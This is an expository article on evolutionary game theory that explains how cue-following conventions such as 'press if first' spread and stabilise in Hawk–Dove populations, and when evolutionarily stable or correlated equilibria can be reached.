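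The case against quasi-conventions as free-standing arrangements holds even without rational agents, although Skyrms states it in terms of them. Suppose a population of drivers obeys the three-colour light, and a variant appears that obeys on red and green but goes on yellow. One time in six, the variant gets 7 where the others get 6, so it averages 4.5 against their 4.33. It therefore spreads under the replicator dynamics, without anyone reasoning about commitment.

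## Skyrms's argument that a shared cue spreads through a population

Going on yellow spreads because a driver who does it earns more than the drivers around her. Skyrms uses the same kind of reasoning to explain how a population without a convention could acquire one. He set out the argument in *Correlated convention*, the fourth chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), and left it largely unchanged in the second edition (2014).

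Skyrms argues that identical reasoners in identical positions can't settle who presses and who yields. A population that evolves without a cue ends up with a mixture of Hawks and Doves, and many of them get hurt. Agents who respond to a cue can invade that mixture, and chance determines which of two opposite rules they all come to follow.

### The curse of symmetry

The chapter opens with lines from Dante's *Paradiso* about a man who starves between two equally distant and equally tempting foods. The idea is much older. Anaximander argued that the earth stays at the centre of the universe because it has no reason to go one way rather than another, and Socrates endorses the principle in Plato's *Phaedo*. The physicist Pierre Curie later stated generally that a symmetrical cause will have an effect with the same symmetry. Skyrms writes that the principle becomes a curse for a rational chooser,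 who seems to have no way of choosing between two equally good options.

The curse is not much of a problem for one person. The medieval theologian al-Ghazali, whom Skyrms discusses in the chapter, thought that a hungry man offered two identical dates would simply take one. The man could also toss a coin, since either date will do.

Two people playing Hawk–Dove have a harder problem if they have the same payoffs and information and reason in the same way, because any reasoning that leads one to press will lead the other to press too. This rules out both pure equilibria, since in each of them the players do different things. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how rational players select an equilibrium requires identical players to get identical strategies, and only the mixed equilibrium meets this requirement. The players can toss coins, but only separately, so in game B they fight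 in one meeting out of four.

A public cue, such as which of two agents arrived first, makes their positions different, so under a theory of rational choice they can have reason to act differently. But the rules "first presses, second yields" and "second presses, first yields" are as symmetric as the original actions were, and neither is better than the other. The agents could agree that following the cue would be a good idea and still have no reason to choose one rule over the other.

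Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, found the same thing for players who meet repeatedly. They can randomise until they happen to act differently, then use that accident to assign their roles from then on. In Hawk–Dove, the player who happened to press could go on pressing, or the two could take turns. They still have to choose among such rules, which in games of pure coordination is itself a coordination problem. But if the players' interests conflict slightly, one rule is often better than all the others, which gives rational players a reason to pick it. So the curse is weaker for people who expect to meet again. It applies fully when strangers meet only once, as in the simplest evolutionary models.

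Skyrms asks what would happen to a population whose members don't reason about the problem at all, instead of looking for a better argument for agents who do. He describes his aims as explanatory rather than normative, so if evolution reaches a convention that rational choice can't, he doesn't count that as a criticism of the theory of rational choice.

### A population with no cue

Without a cue, evolution does no better than the two reasoners, because it too ends at the proportions of the mixed equilibrium. The loss depends on the payoffs and can be much larger than in game B. In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, Skyrms uses a version where a Hawk meeting a Dove gets 4 and the Dove gets 1, two Doves get 2 each, and two Hawks get nothing. The population settles at two-thirds Hawks, so four meetings in nine are fights, and the average payoff is 1 1/3. If everybody followed a cue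 that picked one Hawk and one Dove in each meeting, the average would be 2.5.

Once the population has settled, Hawk and Dove do equally well, so nobody gains by switching between them. Only a strategy outside the original pair can do better. Skyrms credits John Maynard Smith and George Price with suggesting that animals might fight as owners and retreat as intruders. Order of arrival is a simpler cue for showing how such a strategy spreads.

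### How cue-followers take over

Suppose that in every meeting one party arrives first, each is equally likely to be first, and both notice who was. A new type called "press-if-first" appears, which plays Hawk when it arrives first and Dove when it arrives second.

In game B, a press-if-first newcomer averages 0.5 against Hawks and 2.5 against Doves. Both figures are halfway between what a Hawk and a Dove would get, because she plays each part half the time. In a population of half Hawks and half Doves, she therefore averages 1.5, like everybody else. She does better than they do when she meets another press-if-first agent. One of the two presses and the other yields, so they average 2, whereas a Hawk or a Dove averages 1.5 against a press-if-first agent.

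If 10% of the population play press-if-first and the rest are equally divided between Hawks and Doves, the newcomers average 1.55 points and the others 1.5. In the next generation the newcomers make up 10.3%. Their lead is half a point times their share of the population, so it grows as they spread. A group that starts at 1% takes about 310 generations to reach half the population, but only about 20 more to reach 99%.

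The slow start is a weakness because a single press-if-first agent has nobody to share the cue with, and so has no advantage over the Hawks and Doves around her. The replicator equation assumes a population so large that luck averages out, where any positive share is enough for the rule to spread. In a population of a thousand, a lone newcomer's line would probably die out. The rule would need to appear many times, or several individuals would need to adopt it at once. Repeated appearances are at least plausible. In *Evolution*, Skyrms treats mistakes in imitation as a form of mutation, which keeps every strategy present in the population.

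The takeover doesn't depend on the numbers in game B. Write P for the payoff when a Hawk meets a Hawk, T and S for what the Hawk and the Dove get when they meet, and R for what each of two Doves gets. Let

G = T + S − P − R = (T − R) + (S − P).

In every Hawk–Dove game, T is greater than R because Hawk is the better reply to Dove, and S is greater than P because Dove is the better reply to Hawk. So G is always positive. It is 2 in game B and 3 in game A.

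Let b be the share of press-if-first agents and a the share of their opposites, who press if second. Now compare a press-if-first agent with the simple average of a Hawk and a Dove. Against Hawks and Doves there is no difference, for the reason already given. Against another press-if-first agent she averages (T + S)/2, while a Hawk and a Dove would between them average (P + T + S + R)/4. She is ahead by G/4. Against a press-if-second agent, both press when she arrives first and both yield when she arrives second, so she averages (P + R)/2 and is behind by G/4. Putting these together,

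f(press-if-first) − [f(Hawk) + f(Dove)]/2 = (G/4)(b − a).

Suppose first that nobody follows the opposite rule, so a = 0 and the right-hand side is Gb/4. Let h and d be the shares of Hawks and Doves. Under the replicator dynamics, the proportional growth rate of each share is that type's payoff minus the population average. The ratio

b/√(hd)

therefore grows at the proportional rate Gb/4, which is positive as long as there are any press-if-first agents.

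The press-if-first agents can't die out while the ratio rises, because the population would then have to approach all Hawks or all Doves, and near either extreme the rarer of the two recovers. So the ratio rises without limit, which means Hawks or Doves must be dying out. If only Hawks remain with the press-if-first agents, the Hawks earn (S − P)/2 less than those agents. If only Doves remain, the Doves earn (T − R)/2 less. The press-if-first agents therefore take over from any starting point that includes some of them, however few.

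Rare press-if-first agents don't necessarily gain ground in every generation. In game A, if the population is 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, they average 4.3 and the population averages 4.32. They lose a little ground until the share of Hawks falls towards a third. In game B, rare press-if-first agents never do worse than average. For example, if 10% of the population are Hawks, they average 2.3 and the population averages 1.98.

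### Which rule wins

Now let both rules be present. The same comparison between the two types gives

f(press-if-first) − f(press-if-second) = (G/2)(b − a).

Suppose a population in game B has 45% Hawks, 45% Doves, 6% press-if-first and 4% press-if-second. Followers of press-if-first earn 1.51, followers of press-if-second earn 1.49, and Hawks and Doves earn 1.5. Although press-if-second is just as good a rule as press-if-first, its followers would do better to ignore the cue, because they clash too often with the more numerous followers of press-if-first.

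The ratio b/a therefore moves away from 1, whichever side it starts on. Whichever of press-if-first and press-if-second begins with more followers takes over, regardless of how many Hawks and Doves there are at the start. The sets of starting states that lead to each outcome, called basins of attraction, are mirror images of equal size.

If the two groups are exactly equal, neither gains on the other. In game B, a population with 30% Hawks, 30% Doves and 20% of each cue-following type does not change, because everyone averages a payoff of 1.5. So the replicator equation does not break the symmetry by itself, which is consistent with Curie's principle that a symmetric start leads to a symmetric outcome.

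The symmetry breaks because real populations rarely start out perfectly balanced. If a hundred individuals each pick one of the two rules at random, the chance of exactly fifty on each side is about 8%. Even after a tie, chance encounters would soon give one side a small lead, which the dynamics would then enlarge. In *Game time*, a review of the book, Miller (1997) rightly emphasized that the noisy parts of evolution, such as mutation and random drift in small populations, break the symmetries that would leave a rational donkey starving between two piles of hay. Before the process begins, each rule still has the same chance of winning.

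Skyrms distinguishes between showing how something could have evolved and showing that it must have evolved under any plausible dynamics. In cases between the two, one can only describe the range of starting conditions that lead to a result. If a population already contains both responses to order of arrival, its chance of ending up exactly balanced is negligible, so under the replicator dynamics it will almost certainly settle on one of the two conventions. Skyrms can explain which one only by appealing to the population's early history.

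In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) raised a general worry about explanations of this type. They mainly discussed a different game in the book, where two people each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole cake. Skyrms had treated a large basin of attraction as evidence that an outcome was likely to evolve. But the possible outcomes depend on which strategies the modeller allows, and Barrett and colleagues showed that a new stable outcome appears in the cake game if individuals can randomise.

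Randomisers affect the argument about cues much less. Someone who plays Hawk with probability q earns the same on average as a group with a share q of Hawks and the rest Doves, and has the same effect on the people she meets. So the formula for the cue-followers' lead over the average of a Hawk and a Dove doesn't change. Adding other strategies matters more, as the competition between the two opposite rules showed, and the outcome also depends on how agents meet.

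### Genes, imitation and what counts as random

The chapter has separate sections on learning and cultural evolution, and the argument is meant to cover both. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defended the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural evolution by arguing that imitation can produce it. On this reading, the 310 generations in game B are rounds of imitation, which could pass quickly if people copy one another often.

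The connection with individual learning is looser. In *Chance Is All*, Skyrms told Marshall that the replicator dynamics has close connections to trial-and-error learning and is a good place to start, but that the really good results hold for a large class of adaptive dynamics. By that standard, the argument that an established rule persists is stronger than the proof that a lone rule takes over from every mixed start. Once nearly everyone follows a rule, every other strategy has a strictly lower payoff, so almost any process that shifts people towards behaviour with higher payoffs will keep them following it. The takeover proof is less general because it uses the exact form of the replicator equation.

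What is being copied also matters. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, observed that Skyrms stays neutral about whether genes or cultural items are replicating. That is legitimate if only one of them is, but Kitcher noted that if genes and culture both change at once, it isn't obvious that the model applies. Barrett and colleagues asked for evidence that offspring resemble their parents in the relevant strategies at all, whether through genes or learning. They thought experiments could settle this for people alive today, if not for their ancestors.

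The contents of *Evolution of the Social Contract* list a section near the end of the chapter called "Randomness Is in the Eye of the Beholder". The derivation needs very little randomness. Each type must arrive first in half its meetings, whoever the opponent is, but the pattern can be completely predictable. Suppose the party standing to the north counts as "first" on odd days and the party to the south on even days. Anyone with a calendar could work out her role in advance, and the payoffs would be the same. Lasting differences between people would also work. Tall people could always press and short people always yield, as long as height was unrelated to the strategy a person followed.

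The argument fails if one type can get the favourable role more often than others. In game B, a Hawk who always arrived first, without reducing her payoff by hurrying, would average 3 because every cue-follower she met would give way. Cue-followers average only 2 with one another, so Hawks like her would spread and the convention would collapse. Order of arrival is a good cue only where hurrying is difficult or lowers an agent's payoff.

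### A convention that lowers payoffs

In game B everyone gains from the takeover, since the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. Skyrms made a similar point about the general case when he told Marshall that ownership behaviour creates "an expanded game that was better for all". *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) likewise states that individuals in games of conflict can learn a correlated equilibrium that does better than the mixed Nash equilibrium.

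That isn't true of game A if the correlated equilibrium is one that a public cue can produce. A population of cue-followers then averages 4.5, less than the 4 2/3 that a population without a cue averages. The derivation doesn't require the cue to be beneficial, so cue-followers still take over.

A strategy can spread even while making its own followers worse off. Game A has a stable mixture of one-third Hawks and two-thirds Doves. If cue-followers playing press-if-first replace a tenth of each type, the population becomes 30% Hawks, 60% Doves and 10% cue-followers.

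| Type in game A | Before the newcomers | With 10% cue-followers | When all follow the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 4.67 | 4.55 | 3.5 |
| Dove | 4.67 | 4.60 | 4.0 |
| Press-if-first | 4.67 | 4.65 | 4.5 |

The first column gives what a rare cue-follower would earn in the original mixture, and the last column gives what a rare Hawk or Dove would earn among cue-followers. With 10% cue-followers, every type already earns less than before, but cue-followers increase because they earn more than the others.

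Cue-followers lower everybody's payoff by playing Hawk half the time. Only a third of the original population played Hawk, so everybody now faces Hawk more often. The cue-followers recover part of this loss when they meet one another, because they never fight each other, but Hawks and Doves recover none of it. By the end, the meetings between two Doves, which were the best thing about game A, have disappeared.

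A Hawk who appears among the cue-followers averages 3.5 and a Dove averages 4, so both die out. Even a large group of Hawks and Doves would die out, since the cue-followers take over from any mixture of the three types. The population could return to an average payoff of 4 2/3 only if all the cue-followers vanished or stopped noticing who came first.

The mixed equilibrium gives an average payoff of (TS − PR)/G, and the cue gives (T + S)/2. The cue's payoff is always higher if two Doves together get no more than a Hawk and a Dove together. This condition holds in game B and in the version Skyrms uses in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, so his claim of "better for all" is correct for those games. It also holds in the usual biological story, in which two Doves share the prize that a Hawk would have taken whole.

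The convention leaves agents worse off only if two Doves who share peacefully get a good deal more in total than a Hawk and a Dove who yields. Game A barely meets this condition. If two Doves got 5.8 each instead of 6, the average payoff in the mixture would be only 4.375, and the cue would make agents better off.

Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a convention can spread by selection and resist every invasion, yet leave the people who follow it no better off than they would be without it.

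### Where the model gets its starting point

Kitcher doubted that the contests our ancestors faced were symmetrical. He was writing about the bargaining games in the book, but the objection applies at least as well to Hawk–Dove. He argued that when two animals or early humans came across something valuable, one of them usually had the strength, speed or experience to take it with little risk. If the difference was so great that the weaker party would do better to yield whatever the stronger one did, there was no curse of symmetry and no need for a convention. If the difference was smaller, and each still did best by doing the opposite of the other, strength could itself serve as a cue. The objection therefore limits the range of cases that Skyrms's argument covers, but the argument still holds within that range.

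Kitcher also points out that ancestral contests took place in front of other members of the group, who, when they next needed an ally, would remember how each party had behaved. Someone who yielded might get a reputation for weakness, or for being agreeably undemanding. This point is harder to accommodate, because the payoffs in the table would have to include these later effects, which could be large enough to turn Hawk–Dove into a different game.

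Kitcher also distinguished the behaviour that a model explains from people's attitudes to that behaviour. Cue-followers can yield to whoever came first without feeling that the first arrival has a right to the prize, or resenting a latecomer who grabs it. This is a fair account of the chapter's limits, since Skyrms claims to reach only the rudiments of a concept of property.

The most important objection, which Skyrms accepts, is that the derivation starts with agents who already pay attention to who arrived first, although many other differences would have worked as the cue. As he told Marshall, "The correlating device is just put in by the modeler."

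The choice of cue matters because agents who follow different cues don't coordinate with one another. Suppose some agents press if they arrived first, others press if they are taller, and height is unrelated to order of arrival. When the two kinds meet, each is as likely to press as to yield whatever the other does, so in game B they average 1.5, as if both had tossed coins. The larger group then does better than the smaller one, as it did with the two opposite rules. The argument can therefore explain how one cue beats another once both have followers, but not why the population has followers of these particular cues. Herrmann and Skyrms later took up that question with a model in which agents invent the cues.

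## Which correlated equilibria are evolutionarily stable

The takeover argument deals with one public cue and one rule of change. Other theorists have asked a broader question: once a population has settled on a way of acting on what its members observe, when can it keep mutants out? Their theorems cover private information as well as public cues, so they bear on Aumann's privately recommended equilibrium in game A, which gives each player 5, compared with 4.5 from a public cue.

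### Why mixing fails once the roles differ

In game B without a cue, playing Hawk half the time is an ESS, but it stops being one once agents can tell who arrived first. The economist Reinhard Selten proved a general version of this in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published in a journal in 1980). If the two parties to a contest always occupy different roles, and each knows its own, then every ESS is a strict Nash equilibrium. Every ESS is therefore pure, meaning that it prescribes a definite action for each role. Herrmann and Skyrms call the result "rather striking".

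Without a cue, mixing is stable because mutants that depart from it earn less against each other than a native would earn against them. Suppose agents in game B can now see who arrived first, and a mutant always plays Hawk when it arrives first but, like the natives, plays Hawk half the time when it arrives second. When two of these mutants meet, the first arrival plays Hawk against an opponent who mixes as a native would. The first arrival earns 1.5 and the other earns 0.5, so the mutants average 1 against each other. A native also averages 1 against such a mutant. Selection therefore doesn't remove the mutants, and mixing is not an evolutionarily stable strategy.

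The mathematician Stefan Geritz gives the general proof in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011). Suppose that natives in one role have an alternative with the same payoff, and a mutant switches to it in that role only. Its opponent is always in the other role, where mutants and natives behave alike, so the mutant gets the same payoff as a native against any opponent. An ESS has to do better than such a mutant, so it can't leave an equally good alternative in either role. A mixed action always leaves some, because each pure action in the mixture is equally good. Conversely, a strict equilibrium is always an ESS, because every mutant gets a lower payoff against natives than natives do.

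In Hawk–Dove this leaves two stable strategies, press-if-first and press-if-second. Geritz stresses that the kind and size of the difference between the players don't matter as long as both recognise it.

The two parties have to be in different roles in every meeting. Suppose that in game B they arrive together one time in ten. Both are then in the same role, so a mutant that plays Hawk more often in these ties will meet others like itself and get a lower payoff. The stable strategies are now partly mixed. They follow the rule when one party arrived first and play Hawk half the time in ties, which gives everyone an average payoff of 1.95.

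When a player can infer her opponent's role from her own, as with order of arrival, the cue is public, and the two stable conventions in game A each give a payoff of 4.5. A payoff of 5 requires roles that leave a player partly uncertain about what her opponent knows.

### Private information

Martin Cripps studied roles of this kind in 1991, using a model that Koch describes in *Evolution and Correlated Equilibrium* (2008). Nature first assigns one player to the row position and the other to the column position, then gives each a role from a finite list. The roles can be correlated, and a player knows her own but may not know the other's. Cripps proved that every ESS of this larger game produces a strict correlated equilibrium of the original game.

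A player in a row role never meets an opponent in the same role, so by Selten's theorem an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must prescribe, for every role, an action that is strictly better than any other. Suppose a mediator tells the player only the action and not the role. If several roles call for the same action, she can't tell which of them she is in. But that action is strictly best in each of them, so it is also strictly best on average.

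The reverse holds too if nature can supply any roles we like. Take a strict correlated equilibrium and let the mediator's recommendations be the roles. Obeying is then a strict Nash equilibrium of the larger game, and hence an ESS. Aumann's equilibrium with payoff 5 passes this test. Koch works out what each player can earn against an opponent who obeys the one-third device:

| Behaviour in game A | Average payoff against an obedient opponent |
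|---|---|
| Obey | 5 |
| Always play Dove | 4 2/3 |
| Always play Hawk | 4 2/3 |
| Do the opposite of the recommendation | 4 1/3 |

(Koch's text names the wrong pair of strategies as the equilibrium, but the payoffs are correct.) So the private arrangement is as secure against a few mutants as a public cue is. They differ in how the players get the information. Anyone can see the order of arrival, but the one-third device has to correlate the players' information while keeping each from learning what the other has heard, and few natural events will do both.

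Cripps's theorem rules out the best and worst even-handed equilibria of game A, with payoffs of 5.25 and 3.6, because neither is strict, but it doesn't rule out equilibria close to them. A mediator who picks two Doves slightly less than half the time, and otherwise one of each, gives the players almost 5.25. A mediator who picks two Hawks slightly less than one time in five, and otherwise one of each, gives them slightly more than 3.6. Obeying is strictly best in both cases. Depending on the device, a stable convention in game A can therefore give the players any payoff between 3.6 and 5.25.

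Some games have no stable convention. Viossat (2007) extended an observation by Cripps to a large family of rock-paper-scissors games, in which independent mixing is the only correlated equilibrium. That equilibrium isn't strict, so no assignment of roles can produce an ESS.

The theorem requires that nature tell the players their positions. Suppose a single population plays game A with the one-third device, and each agent hears "Hawk" or "Dove" without learning whether she is the row or the column player. Obeying the device is still an ESS, but so is playing Dove on hearing "Hawk" and, on hearing "Dove", playing Hawk two-thirds of the time. An agent who hears "Hawk" knows that her opponent heard "Dove" and will probably play Hawk, so she does better by playing Dove. One who hears "Dove" faces a Hawk a third of the time, which leaves her indifferent. The mixture is stable because two agents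 who both heard "Dove" can meet, so mutants that depart from it do worse against each other than the residents do against them. This population averages about 4.2, less than it would get by ignoring the device, and its pattern of play is not a strict correlated equilibrium.

### Correlation through who meets whom

In *Correlated equilibrium in evolutionary models with subpopulations*, Lenzo and Sarver (2006) give each player position its own population, made up of several subpopulations. Some subpopulations meet each other more often than they would by chance, and the replicator dynamics then changes the shares of the different actions. All the correlation comes from the matching, so agents don't need to observe cues or have a rule for responding to them.

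Aumann's device is easy to build this way. The row and column populations each have a large group of Doves and a small group of Hawks. A third of all meetings are between the two groups of Doves, a third are between row Hawks and column Doves, and a third are between row Doves and column Hawks. The two groups of Hawks never meet. A Dove meets Hawks and Doves equally often and earns 4 on average, whereas a mutant Hawk in the same group would earn 3.5. A Hawk earns 7, whereas a mutant Dove in the same group would earn 6. No mutant can spread within any group, and the average payoff across all meetings is 5.

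Lenzo and Sarver proved that every correlated equilibrium corresponds to a stationary state of some model like this, meaning a state that doesn't change if nothing disturbs it. Stationarity is a weak property that even independent mixing has. Their more relevant result is that a state corresponds to a correlated equilibrium if it is stationary with every action present in every subpopulation, if small disturbances to it stay small, or if the population approaches it from a starting point where every action is present. They also gave an example of a stable state whose pattern of play is not an average of Nash equilibria, so a public cue could not produce it. If the subpopulations meet independently, the same three kinds of state correspond to Nash equilibria instead.

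Non-random pairing can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though that cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium. In Skyrms's example, cooperators meet cooperators because they cooperate, so an agent who starts defecting also gets different opponents. In Lenzo and Sarver's model, by contrast, an agent who changes her action stays in her subpopulation and keeps meeting the same people. She gains only if the new action is a better reply to them, which is the test for a correlated equilibrium.

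The matching is a fixed part of the model. In the Hawk–Dove version, Hawks earn 7 and the Doves in the same population earn 4. If Doves could move into the Hawks' group, many would, and the proportions that the arrangement depends on would change. The result therefore applies better to groups that people are born into or can't easily leave than to Skyrms's strangers, who swap roles from one meeting to the next.

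### Recommendations as cues

Another approach builds correlation into the definition of stability. In *Evolutionarily Stable Correlation*, Kim and Wong (2017) defined an analogue of the ESS for correlated equilibria and proved that it includes the ordinary ESS as a special case. According to Koch, an earlier version of their work dealt with symmetric two-action games, such as Hawk–Dove, and had each player privately hear a recommended action. Aumann's device works this way, so the approach covers the equilibrium with payoff 5. Since obeying is strictly best, a rare mutant that disobeys is immediately at a disadvantage.

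If the new concept includes every ordinary ESS, it must include half-and-half mixing in game B, which Selten's theorem excludes. The two results are consistent because the agents have different information in each case. To produce half-and-half mixing, a mediator would draw the two recommendations independently, so a player could infer nothing about her opponent's recommendation from her own. Mutants therefore couldn't use the recommendations to sort out who presses and who yields, as they can with order of arrival.

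Koch objects to treating the messages as recommendations, because a population may settle on some other response to them. His example is a game in which two players each earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. A device tells them both to take one action or both to take the other, and they do equally well if everyone does the opposite of what it says. The same is true of Hawk–Dove when the device uses a fair coin to decide which player to tell "Hawk" and which to tell "Dove". A population in which everyone plays the opposite is just as stable as one in which everyone obeys. The messages are only features of the situation that agents can learn to use, like order of arrival.

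Koch, an economist who later published as Lars Metzger, therefore has nature draw a state of the world, about which each player learns something. He calls what they learn "signals", though nobody sends them. Each agent has a rule that assigns an action to each signal, and the rules compete within separate populations of row and column players. The device can be public or private, so the model covers both the coin and the equilibrium with payoff 5.

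Drawing on earlier theorems about ordinary games, Koch shows that if a population stays near a stationary state after any small disturbance, that state is a correlated equilibrium. If the population also returns to the state, the equilibrium is strict. Conversely, a population at any strict correlated equilibrium returns to it after a small disturbance, both under the replicator dynamics and under a wide class of related processes. In these processes, roughly, a rule that earns less than some mixture of other rules grows more slowly than that mixture. Strict correlated equilibria therefore persist among agents who copy successful rules, largely regardless of exactly how they copy.

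Sometimes a set of equilibria is stable although no single member of the set is. In one of Koch's examples, the row players have two rules that each give them a payoff of 2, so the population can drift freely between them. The column players' best reply stays the same, but their payoff varies between 5 and 7 as the row players drift. Selection can't correct these changes, even though the population stays within a stable set of conventions. This doesn't happen in Hawk–Dove with payoffs like those of games A and B.

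### When the cue can be tampered with

So far we have assumed that no one can influence the device. Koch also asks whether a population would want to change it if everyone kept following the same rules. He calls a device robust if no population would prefer a different state of the world to one that actually occurs.

Aumann's device fails badly. The row players earn 7 in the state where only they press, 6 where nobody does, and 2 where only the column players press, so they would prefer the first state every time. Suppose they could shift probability to it from the state they like least, leaving the state where nobody presses at one third. Obeying would remain strictly best until the probability of their least favourite state fell to one sixth. At that point the row players would average about 5.8 and the column players about 4.2. If they went any further, a row player who heard "Dove" would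 do better to press, because her opponent would be so likely to yield, and the convention would collapse.

The fair coin fails as well, because each side would do better if it always landed in that side's favor. Koch proves more generally that if no population gets the same payoff from two different outcomes, an arrangement is both stable and robust only if everyone plays the same strict Nash equilibrium whatever they observe. In Hawk–Dove, one population must always press and the other always yield. A 2018 revision of the paper lets selection act on the signals themselves.

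This standard is severe because a device fails if anyone would want to change it, even if nobody can. Nobody can change who is taller, for example, however much the shorter party might wish to. Koch also assumes that people stick to their rules while someone rigs the device. His row and column players belong to separate populations with opposed interests, whereas in Skyrms's model everyone is sometimes first and sometimes second. No group in that model gains from making first arrivals press more often, although an individual would gain from arriving first more often. The theorem is best read as a warning about cues that people can influence, such as order of arrival when hurrying takes little effort.

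### What stability leaves open

These results support Skyrms's account of how conventions persist, but they are much less informative about which convention a population will have.

Suppose agents notice two unrelated differences, such as who arrived first and who is taller, and that each difference is present in every meeting. There are four stable rules, since priority can go to the first, the second, the taller or the shorter. With three differences there are 16, because rules can now combine them, for example by letting whoever is ahead on at least two of the three press. With five there are 65,536. Each of these rules is an ESS and gives a payoff of 2 in game B. Herrmann and Skyrms report a similar complaint from the theoretical biologist Ilan Eshel, who pointed out in 2005 that giving way to the person with the longer thumb would prevent fights as well as respecting ownership does.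 Eshel concluded that we can't explain the rules we observe from stability alone and must also know something about the population's history.

Stability also does not imply that a population without a convention could acquire one. Geritz considers agents whose payoff falls slightly when they find out which role they are in. If this reduces cue-followers' payoffs in game B by 0.1 per meeting, they average 1.9 with one another, while a Hawk or a Dove among them averages 1.5, so the convention is stable. But in a population of half Hawks and half Doves, a rare cue-follower averages 1.4 while everyone else averages 1.5. Cue-followers can spread only if they already make up more than a fifth of the population. This barrier disappears in Skyrms's takeover argument, where observing the cue does not reduce payoffs. However, that argument relies on the replicator dynamics as well as on stability,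 and in some games the same dynamics eliminates every strategy that a correlated equilibrium uses.

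## When populations fail to reach a correlated equilibrium

A population that has reached a strict correlated equilibrium can usually keep it, but in some games, whether it can reach one depends on where it starts. Viossat (2007), in *The replicator dynamics does not lead to correlated equilibria*, describes games in which the replicator dynamics can eliminate every strategy used in any correlated equilibrium.

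### Rock–Paper–Scissors with a fourth strategy

Viossat's games add a fourth strategy to Rock–Paper–Scissors. A win pays ε, which is between 0 and 1, a loss costs 1, and a tie pays nothing. Rock, Paper and Scissors each get −α against the fourth strategy. The fourth gets −(1 − ε)/3 + α against each of them and 0 against itself, where α is positive but smaller than (1 − ε)/3. With ε = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the payoffs to the row strategy are:

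| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Paper** | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Fourth** | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The only correlated equilibrium is for everyone to play the fourth strategy. Rock, Paper and Scissors do equally well against the fourth, so a player choosing among those three can ignore the chance that her opponent plays it. If a correlated equilibrium sometimes had both players using the original three strategies, it would therefore have to mix them as ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors does, with all nine pairs equally likely. But a player told to play Rock would then average −0.2 against those three strategies, and she could get −0.1 by switching to the fourth. The fourth also does better than Rock against an opponent who plays the fourth, so she would never follow the instruction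 to play Rock.

The fourth strategy beats an even mixture of the other three, but a population rarely stays near an even mixture. When nearly everyone plays Rock, Rock earns about 0, the fourth strategy earns −0.1, and Paper earns 0.4. Paper takes over, then Scissors, then Rock again. Whenever one of the three dominates, the fourth earns less than average and its share shrinks.

The fourth strategy can recover a little during the switches. When the population is half Rock and half Paper, the average payoff is −0.15, which is less than the fourth strategy gets. But the switches are short, and each period of dominance lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so the fourth strategy loses more than it gains over a full cycle. If it starts out rare and the other three are far enough from an even mixture, its share falls towards zero.

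Averaging play over time doesn't recover the correlated equilibrium, because the only strategy that equilibrium uses has disappeared. Viossat contrasts this with Josef Hofbauer's result that average play under the replicator dynamics approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In the cycle, two players who meet are nearly always playing the same strategy, so they average about 0. A player who committed in advance to the fourth strategy would get −0.1, so she has no reason to do so. But if she were told "Rock", she would know that her opponent was almost certainly playing Rock too, and she would switch to Paper.

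The example doesn't depend on exact payoffs or on the replicator equation. In *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, Viossat (2009) proved that the same thing happens in an open set of games, so small enough changes to any of the payoffs don't change this outcome. It also happens under the best-response dynamics, in which agents occasionally switch to whatever does best against the current population, and under many processes in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. For the replicator and best-response dynamics, the result still holds if individuals can randomise.

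Viossat describes some limits of these results in a longer version of the paper. The equilibrium that disappears is strict, so a population that starts close enough to it will return to it, though the payoffs can be chosen to make its basin of attraction arbitrarily small. The theorems also cover only a single population. For two populations, he could show only that the equilibrium strategies die out from some starting points, and those starting points might be exceptional.

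This elimination can't happen in games with two actions per player, such as Hawk–Dove, or in symmetric games with three. For the three-action case, *Replicator Dynamics and Correlated Equilibrium* (Viossat 2004) proved that selection instead eliminates the strategies that no correlated equilibrium uses. If Hawk–Dove players can see who arrived first, they have four strategies, but each belongs to some equilibrium. Hawk and Dove appear in the mixed equilibrium, and each of the two cue-following rules is a convention. Selection therefore can't remove every equilibrium strategy, though a population may still fail to reach a convention for other reasons.

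### Hawk–Dove between two populations

Many conflicts are between members of different populations, such as buyers and sellers haggling over a house. If every meeting pairs a member of one population with a member of the other, membership can serve as the cue. Agents don't need a rule that mentions membership, because each population can develop its own habits.

Let x be the share of Hawks in the first population and y their share in the second. In game B, a Hawk in the first population earns 3(1 − y) and a Dove earns 2 − y. The replicator equations are

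dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Hawks in each population do well when the other population has few Hawks. Suppose the first population has 60% Hawks and the second has 40%. Hawks in the first then earn 1.8 and Doves earn 1.6. In the second, Hawks earn 1.2 and Doves earn 1.4. In the next generation the Hawk shares are about 63% and 36%, and a generation later they are about 66% and 32%. Eventually the first population is all Hawk and the second is all Dove.

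Neither population changes if both have exactly half Hawks, but this balance is unstable. If u and v are small departures from one half in the two populations, then du/dt is approximately −v/2 and dv/dt is approximately −u/2. The sum u + v therefore shrinks at rate 1/2, while the gap u − v grows at rate 1/2, which makes the balance a saddle. The populations settle there only if their shares of Hawks are exactly equal. If they have 90% and 89% Hawks, both first become less aggressive because fighting is so common, but the gap never closes, and the slightly more aggressive population eventually plays Hawk every time.

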